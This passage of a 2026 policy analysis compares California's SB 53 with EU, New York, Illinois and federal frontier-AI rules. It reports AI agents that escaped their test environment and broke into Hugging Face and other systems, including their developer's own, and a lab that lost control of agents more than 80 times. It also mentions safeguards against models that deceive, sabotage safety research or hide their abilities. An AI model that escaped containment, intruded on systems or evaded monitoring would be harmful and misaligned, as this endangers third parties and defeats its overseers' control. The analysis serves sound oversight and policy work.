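If the developer deletes the promise only from the voluntary policy, SB 53 does not require it to notify anyone or give a reason, but it must keep the filters running because the promise is still in the compliance framework. If the promise had appeared only in the voluntary policy, the developer could delete it and switch the filters off the same day. Advertising the filters after that would probably be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

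A developer that deletes the promise from its compliance framework may also switch the filters off, but it must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek a fine for a missed deadline but not for a poor justification. The framework must still describe the developer's approach to safeguards.

If the developer switches the filters off and changes neither document, it breaks the law. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that failing to follow one's own framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Telling the public that the filters were still running could be a second violation. Without an audit, California depends on an employee, an outside researcher or the developer itself to reveal the breach. If the promise was only in the voluntary policy, the developer has not broken its duty to follow its framework, so the state would have to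 show that it misled people.

Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its voluntary policy, so SB 53 did not require the long explanation that Anthropic published. However, the boundary between voluntary policies and legal frameworks may be less firm than the companies would like. OpenAI writes that its legal framework and its Preparedness Framework "together describe" its practices, and the Attorney General could try to argue that this makes both binding. OpenAI could reply that it has named only one as its framework under SB 53.

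### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

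The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had then broken its own rules. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against such models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

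OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability in its tests and that its internal experts agreed. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had tried to clarify the rule in the report it published with the model.

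The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to follow, and be honest about, a plan that it chooses itself and can change when it likes.

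Based on public information, the breach is plausible but unproven. SB 53 protects statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, which may cover OpenAI's claim to have complied. That protection does not cover the duty to follow the framework, so a court could accept that OpenAI was sincere and still find that it had misread its own rule. If the clarification changed what the framework required, OpenAI arguably should have published it as an amendment, with a justification.

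The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not publicly brought a case over the release. Three months later, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. The disputed safeguards are in the older document.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the break-in was close to the loss of control that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, but California said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

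The conclusion is unsurprising because SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody, and its clause on deceptive models is narrow. The EU Code covers a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is killed or injured.

Senator Scott Wiener told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake and that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047, which did not make death or injury a condition of reporting. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 might also have helped, because it included a requirement, later deleted, that companies tell the state when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

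The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI had passed the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, at which it had promised to "halt further development" of a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

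Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that July that several experts thought the models met this description. Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition supported them, but noted that OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise, because the first part requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer the question directly, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

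The attack also weakened OpenAI's February defense. The agents had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. They ran on newer models, so the attack does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it makes it harder to argue that the extra safeguards were still unnecessary in July.

Even if the experts are right about the threshold, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to stop. OpenAI copied the definition of Critical almost word for word into the top cyber tier of its Frontier Governance Framework, but it did not copy the promise to halt development. The framework says a model may be approved for further development if its risk is acceptable, which implies a limit without stating one. The explicit promise, OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a pause commitment, is only in its voluntary policy. California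 can most easily enforce the framework, which OpenAI published separately for the law.

Another passage could cause OpenAI more trouble. OpenAI states in the framework's security section that it runs models in isolated environments and restricts their outgoing connections by default. If the July test environment did not meet that description, the state could say that OpenAI had broken its framework. OpenAI could answer that the agents broke out of an isolated environment, and that the framework covers models used inside the company only "in some cases".

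### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. It does not cite SB 53, which is in a separate chapter of the Business and Professions Code.

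The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant monitoring, when in fact its test environment was flawed and it missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because, before testing, OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous.

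In addition to the Hugging Face incident, the complaint describes attacks by OpenAI's agents on databases of widely used code, public information websites, foreign government databases that hold health records, and OpenAI's own systems. It also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI would presumably find that number hard to dispute, since it supplied the number itself. A court has yet to decide any of these allegations.

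The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Under them, it is asking for court orders as well as the kind of fine that SB 53 allows, and those orders could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The state also doesn't have to show that anyone died or that the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 could still play a part, because a business practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

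Published policies may still matter in the case. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and cites the company's public assurances as evidence that it misled people. A framework can therefore create legal risk under ordinary consumer protection law, even where SB 53 does not make it binding. This gives companies another reason to be careful about what they promise, including in documents they call voluntary.

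The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction, saying the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If SB 53 had required reports of incidents like these, the Attorney General would have had less need to demand them.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The objection has some basis, since Anthropic had also disclosed attacks by one of its models during testing. But the complaint is also about repeated incidents and a failure to cooperate, not only the one attack.

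A third route is a private lawsuit. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law against unauthorized computer access. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

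### What the Carnegie report says the law needs

Six days before the state sued, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long report on how to carry out SB 53. Its contributors include people who worked on the expert report that inspired the law, among them Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the subject. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

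Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. If lawmakers act before they understand the risks, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for certainty, they may act too late. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say more should follow. California still has to make important choices, including how detailed frameworks must be, which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

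According to the report, California needs to strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies, and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The events of 2026 support both points. No independent body was required to settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the state had to use subpoenas to learn about losses of control.

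The third need is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems fully automate AI research and each generation builds a more capable one. Much of this could happen inside a company before it releases anything. SB 53's main tool for that stage is the confidential summary of risks from internal use, which each company writes about itself.

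## Developers' proposals for stricter and for national law in 2026

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it leave the most important choices to companies, which set their own danger thresholds and mostly decide what to do when a model crosses one. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both said the United States needed stricter rules. Their proposals differ considerably in how much discretion they would leave to companies, and some would have overridden the state laws already in force.

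### Two national plans in June

OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for a federal law eight days apart. OpenAI's *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and it asks Congress to override state law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it described the risk thresholds, measurement methods or assessment bodies. If Congress enacted the most detailed part first, state laws could be overridden before anything comparable replaced them.

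Anthropic's plan came with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Amodei. In it, he defends the company's earlier support for laws that required little more than disclosure. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how the risks would appear or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have produced paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for "more serious and binding regulation", modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

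Under Anthropic's plan, qualified third parties would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a public agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

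Developers already let outsiders test their models, as the plan proposes, but the government's power to block a release has no basis in their current practice. The closest precedent in company policy is the pause commitment, which Anthropic had dropped four months earlier. SB 53 lets a company release a risky model if the company itself concludes that the model is acceptable, whereas under this plan the government could still block the release.

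According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the plan, Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposed. Even then, states should remain free to regulate everything outside the specific safety functions the federal law covers.

### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that a model could not get around the company's internal controls.

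OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition seems to exclude attacks by an agent on only its own developer's systems, which some of OpenAI's agents carried out, according to California's complaint.

OpenAI based the request on practices it was only just adopting. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reported on 9 September that the company had isolated its research systems more strongly and expanded its monitoring of models using tools in training and tests. It had also begun monitoring everything its new model Astra did, including the model's written reasoning. The safety frameworks of 2023 took two years to become a legal duty in California, but OpenAI was asking for its new monitoring to become law within weeks of starting it.

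The amendments would have kept SB 53's basic design but put the duty to monitor in the statute, so a company could not remove it by editing its framework. OpenAI later added that developers should promptly notify an organisation whose protected systems their models had broken into. According to the state, OpenAI had learned of the attack from Hugging Face in July, so a duty to notify would be of little use without monitoring.

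Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. He found it "a little funny" that OpenAI called itself a supporter of SB 53, since the company had backed the law only after Newsom signed it. OpenAI wrote shortly before the legislative session ended, and in November wider incident reporting was still only a recommendation.

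### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July.

The draft required outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators needed no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

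To stop a dangerous model, the department would have had to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The judge would have owed no deference to the department or to the independent evaluator, and would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that nothing in it required the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

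The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably have made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

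Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft only translated the June plan into legislative language for offices that had asked to see it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state law so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He said Anthropic wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He added that the draft's threshold for catastrophic risk came straight from California law.

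Mowshowitz was unconvinced. He wrote that the California threshold had always been a compromise with industry, and that the Hugging Face attack had since shifted the balance of power. He thought the government should be able to take a model down before arguing about it in court, because some mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo.

Amodei gave a fuller account in December, in a reply to a critic that appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He took responsibility for the mistakes and agreed that the draft overrode too much state law. He said he had not read the text himself because Anthropic had not meant it as a serious attempt to pass a complete bill. He also said that Anthropic has always lobbied for exactly what it publishes. That is hard to accept for this draft, because it omitted the June plan's proposal that the government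 authorise and inspect private evaluators.

In defence of the courts, he argued that an agency that can block models as it pleases never has to follow a rigorous process and may become lax about what it approves. He said an agency tends to be stricter when it must justify its decisions to a judge. This is a fair argument for making officials give reasons, but not for having a judge ignore the evaluator's expertise or weigh only the harm of blocking a model.

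### Amodei's November outline

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five elements that he thinks any effective law should have. Two of them, risk assessments and outside testing with audits, build on what California and Illinois already require. A third would place evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees. Anthropic had begun doing this voluntarily, and a White House accord in September had encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar.

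The other two would limit how fast companies may develop AI. One would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The other would let the government slow or block development when the safety risks were too high. No company had an established practice of this kind for lawmakers to copy, though Anthropic described some first voluntary steps. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would then build the most powerful AI first.

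A developer under such a law would still write risk assessments, but outsiders would have seen the evidence behind them. The developer would also no longer decide for itself when to proceed. The outline goes well beyond the October draft in both respects.

It also reverses the draft's position on state law. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also writes that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. This is consistent with Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes.

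The outline had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### California's plan to set the standards itself

Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, returned to one of its ideas after the attacks of 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that he had ordered agencies to develop new safety plans that included a "kill switch" for dangerous models. The state published its recommendations on 18 November.

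The first proposal, as summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release, report more kinds of incident, and prepare verified ways to contain and shut down their models. The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

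This would end the central arrangement of SB 53, under which the Attorney General can ask whether OpenAI or Google has kept the promises in its framework but has no official standard for judging the promises themselves. With a state baseline, a weak framework would itself be a violation, even if the company followed it. The shutdown power would go further than SB 1047, which let developers choose the conditions for a shutdown.

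Whoever writes the bill will face an objection raised in the debate over SB 1047, that nobody yet knows the best practices well enough to prescribe them. Incidents such as the July attacks make some standards easier to write, for instance on isolating test environments, but they are little help in deciding how much biological risk is acceptable.

The proposals are not law. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety," he said. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting. Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the state's framework or treat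 it as a minimum.

### The bills before Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the closest to existing state law because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect after 18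 months.

The MONITOR Act would change the companies' position most directly, because they would have to persuade an official before releasing a model instead of defending their conduct in court afterwards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer and its evaluators would make the initial judgment, and the government would step in only against models it considered dangerous.

It is uncertain whether any of these proposals will become law. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders want legislation on AI. But Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may not be receptive, and Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

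### Preemption

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. It can also replace state rules on a few subjects and leave the rest alone. Cimino cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as fields where Congress already uses preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law.

The attempts of 2025 were cruder. Government Technology reported in June that President Trump's spending package included a moratorium on state regulation of AI, which would have blocked state rules without creating federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Supporters then considered using the annual defence bill. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* judged that attempt unlikely to succeed, and pointed out that an ordinary bill would need the votes of several Democratic senators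 to overcome a filibuster. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Because a president cannot repeal state laws by order, it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

Amodei says Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium and spent heavily against later attempts. That is one reason the October draft caused such anger. Cimino's explanation was that some members of Congress will not vote for safety rules unless the bill also restrains regulation somewhere, so a federal deal has to offer limits on state law in return.

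OpenAI's position has moved less than its new support for state bills suggests. In 2025 it asked California to exempt companies that had signed the EU Code or a federal agreement, and its June blueprint would override state law. Lehane now calls the company's approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules that Congress eventually turns into a national standard. He writes that this should not freeze requirements, but does not say whether a state could still go further after Congress acts. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, complained that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

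Google told the White House in March 2025 that federal law should override state rules on frontier models. Meta has instead funded a super PAC to oppose state regulation.

A ceiling would prevent state laws like one proposed in the Massachusetts senate, which would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, three times as often as the Illinois audit. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies disagree about the proposal. OpenAI says it supports independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation, so its objection may be to the frequency or the details.

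| Proposal in 2026 | Who would judge whether a model is safe enough | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Independent assessors, largely undefined | Overrides it |
| Anthropic's June plan | The government, advised by outside testers | Overrides it only on the subjects covered, if the federal law is at least as strong as the plan |
| OpenAI's August request | The developer | Strengthens SB 53 |
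| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to block a model | Overrides the California, New York and Illinois laws |
| Amodei's November outline | Outside evaluators and the government | Mainly a floor |
| California's recommendations | The state and independent testers | Would become state law |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, with different powers in each | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

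The July version of the FRONTIER Act was much less favourable to the states. According to Hashim, it would have overridden the same three laws as Anthropic's draft, though it would not have stopped state courts from suspending a model.

Developers often present a national law as a way to bind every rival, but it would add little disclosure, because SB 53 probably already covers all five of the largest American developers. A national law could add more by requiring what no state yet does, such as approval before release, and by using federal agencies' access to classified information. If it barred states from going beyond SB 53, it would end Illinois's audits and California's power to adopt its own recommendations, and only another act of Congress could restore them.

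### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of these proposals often say that the leading developers want regulation because it protects them from competition. Many compliance costs are roughly fixed, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If monitoring, audits and compliance staff cost $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.04%.

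Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes systems for controlling AI, made this argument about OpenAI's August request. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new teams, technology and review committees would slow smaller developers down and give established companies a "moat", though he added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI's own statements give his premise some support. It said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it warned in its 2025 letter to Newsom that young companies often cannot absorb costs that large ones can.

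David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has made the charge most prominently. Axios reported that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In August, according to Fortune (2026), he had warned that models would wait in long queues for approval while China accepted no such limits, and that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". Fortune's writer replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is weak because opening a restaurant doesn't take hundreds of millions of dollars.

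Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow down. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. His objection supports having public officials set the limit, as California and the congressional sponsors propose.

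The usual reply to the charge is that the laws exempt small companies. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 reserve their main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and Lehane wants federal rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". A startup below the threshold has few duties and may have an advantage over the companies above it. This answers most of the charge against the existing laws. The reply is weaker for companies just above the threshold, and lawmakers could lower the threshold later. The charge also applies more strongly to California's recommendations, because the governor's office says the baseline standards should apply to all AI companies. Kimura gave no figures for a mid-sized developer's compliance costs, so it is hard to tell how large the effect would be.

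The companies' behaviour is better evidence. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047. As some of the largest developers, they should have welcomed it if strict rules reliably shut out competitors. Amodei says the big companies disliked it far more than they dislike most legislation. He also says he read economic research on regulatory capture at the time and found the argument made little sense for AI, though he is not a neutral judge.

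The record better fits another kind of capture, in which an industry weakens the rules meant for it. According to Amodei, SB 53's author had to make concessions until at least one large developer besides Anthropic stopped opposing the bill. Anthropic's own October draft would have let a developer hire an evaluator that had certified itself, and would have barred states from requiring anything better.

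## Which practices became law, and how law compares with other ways of binding rivals

The EU's Code of Practice, which is based on the AI Act, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois now cover frontier developers' safety practices. The EU column in the table applies to companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits begin in 2028.

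| Practice | EU Code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary only if needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report on each new model | Detailed, to the AI Office | Public | Public | Public |
| Incident reporting | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
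| Whistleblower protection | None of its own | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | None | California's rules plus a broader state law |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Fixed risk thresholds | Company sets them in advance | Company sets them | Company sets them | Company sets them |
| Required safeguards | Company chooses them, but security must aim to stop a specified kind of attacker | Company describes its own | Company describes its own in detail | Company describes its own |
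| Pause commitment | No release if the company judges the risk unacceptable | None | None | None |

All four sets of rules rely on a plan that the company writes and must then follow, and none sets the level of danger at which a developer has to act. In the three states, the duties that became law mostly require companies to produce documents. The provisions that would have let a court or an official overrule a company's judgment did not become law: the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, New York's proposed ban on releasing dangerous models, and a similar ban in a rival Illinois bill.

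Lawmakers made only some common company practices compulsory, and they also required one that was not common. Frameworks and model reports were common before they became compulsory. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR examined also contained conditions for halting deployment, but no state adopted those conditions. All four regimes require incidents to be reported to a government, although this was not a common practice.

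The EU asks more of a company's framework than the states do. Signatories to the Code must keep their frameworks up to the state of the art, assess four named risks, and hold back any model whose risks they find unacceptable. The states mostly require a company to describe what it does. The state laws are more transparent, because the public can read documents that in Europe may go only to the regulator. They are also harder to opt out of. Meta declined to sign the Code and can try to show compliance with the AI Act another way, but it has no such choice in California.

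### Fines for a company with $10 billion in revenue

Europe and the states differ most on penalties. The table shows each maximum penalty for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue.

| Regime | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% | 11 days |
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.01% to 0.03% | 53 minutes to 2.6 hours |
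| Illinois | $3 million for a repeat violation | 0.03% | 2.6 hours |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European Commission's maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum of $1 million. The EU maximum rises with revenue, reaching $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, while California's stays the same. Neither the Commission nor California has announced a fine under these rules.

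### When a rival will comply

A simple inequality illustrates how much the fines can achieve. If a company cares only about money, it will comply with a rule when

p × F + R > C

F is the fine, and p is the chance that the authorities discover a breach and win the penalty, so p × F is the expected penalty. R is the business the company expects to lose from damage to its reputation if it does not comply. C is the cost of complying. The numbers below are invented.

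Suppose compliance costs the $10 billion company $20 million a year. In California, even if it were certain to be punished for one violation, it would be fined only $1 million, so it complies only if it expects the damage to its reputation to cost more than $19 million. In the EU, the maximum fine alone is enough to make compliance worthwhile if the chance of punishment is above about 7%.

A rule that delays a model costs much more to follow. If a month's delay costs the company a tenth of that month's revenue, C is about $83 million. A handful of state fines would barely affect the decision to comply, and the EU's fine would be enough on its own only if the chance of punishment were at least 28%.

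The state laws therefore have to work mostly through reputation. A law can also reduce C, because part of the cost of being careful is business lost to less careful rivals, and a developer loses less of it when those rivals must take the same care. Anthropic made much the same argument when it endorsed SB 53.

Without a law, F is zero, so reputation has to outweigh the whole cost. That is plausible for publishing a framework but much less so for withholding a finished model. Incident reporting is different because an admission can itself hurt the company's reputation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI still disclosed incidents in 2026. But companies that disclose voluntarily can decide what to leave out.

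The inequality leaves out regulators' powers other than fines. The Commission, for example, can restrict a model, which might cost a developer far more than $300 million. The inequality also leaves out the fact that some companies adopt a practice because their leaders think it is right.

### Imitation without a law

Frameworks first spread without any penalty. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, although OpenAI credits METR with the idea. Each company that adopted a framework chose its own commitments and could withdraw them at any time.

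Developers' record of copying each other's safety practices has been weaker since then. When Williams and Freund reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports in early 2026, they found no other frontier developer that explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed with a model. They also feared that rivals would drop their own pause commitments, as Anthropic had. OpenAI's framework for SB 53, published three months later, omits the company's earlier promise to halt development, but there is no evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic.

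The Seoul commitments of 2024 set a deadline, and companies made them to governments. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later, and their frameworks were due by early 2025. METR's list in December 2025 contained only twelve companies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had missed the deadline by many months. Three of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published frameworks before the summit. The commitments therefore led at most nine of the other seventeen signatories to publish one.

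That is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty, but compliance was weaker on the more demanding commitment to stop if a model's risks were too high. Four of the twelve frameworks had no conditions for halting development, and three had none for halting deployment. Anthropic, also a signatory, later removed its pause commitment, though it publicly explained the change, as the Seoul text required.

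### Government testers and export controls

Some developers have agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models. In May 2026 the centre said it would evaluate models before release and carry out research, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Officials said the Trump administration had renegotiated agreements made during Joe Biden's presidency, which suggests that the terms depend on who is president. The agreements cover only the companies that sign them. Testing gives the government information about a model but does not by itself oblige the developer to add a safeguard.

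The government went beyond testing a month later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to remove them from public access. Ten days earlier, the president had specified in an order that it did not authorise a compulsory licensing system. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before a broad release. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's review of models is now voluntary in name only.

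The centre is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its main point. OpenAI complied with a request just after seeing a rival lose access to the public. In the inequality, F had become the value of an entire product launch. None of the four safety regimes has yet affected a release so directly.

Even so, this kind of pressure is a poor way to spread a particular safety practice. The administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models in August but did not publish it, so developers cannot tell from the public record which safeguards would satisfy the government. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the White House to release the text, partly because Congress would need it when writing its own rules. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard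 to detect, and a later president could abandon the arrangement without repealing a law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Each agreed to four layers of control:

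- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

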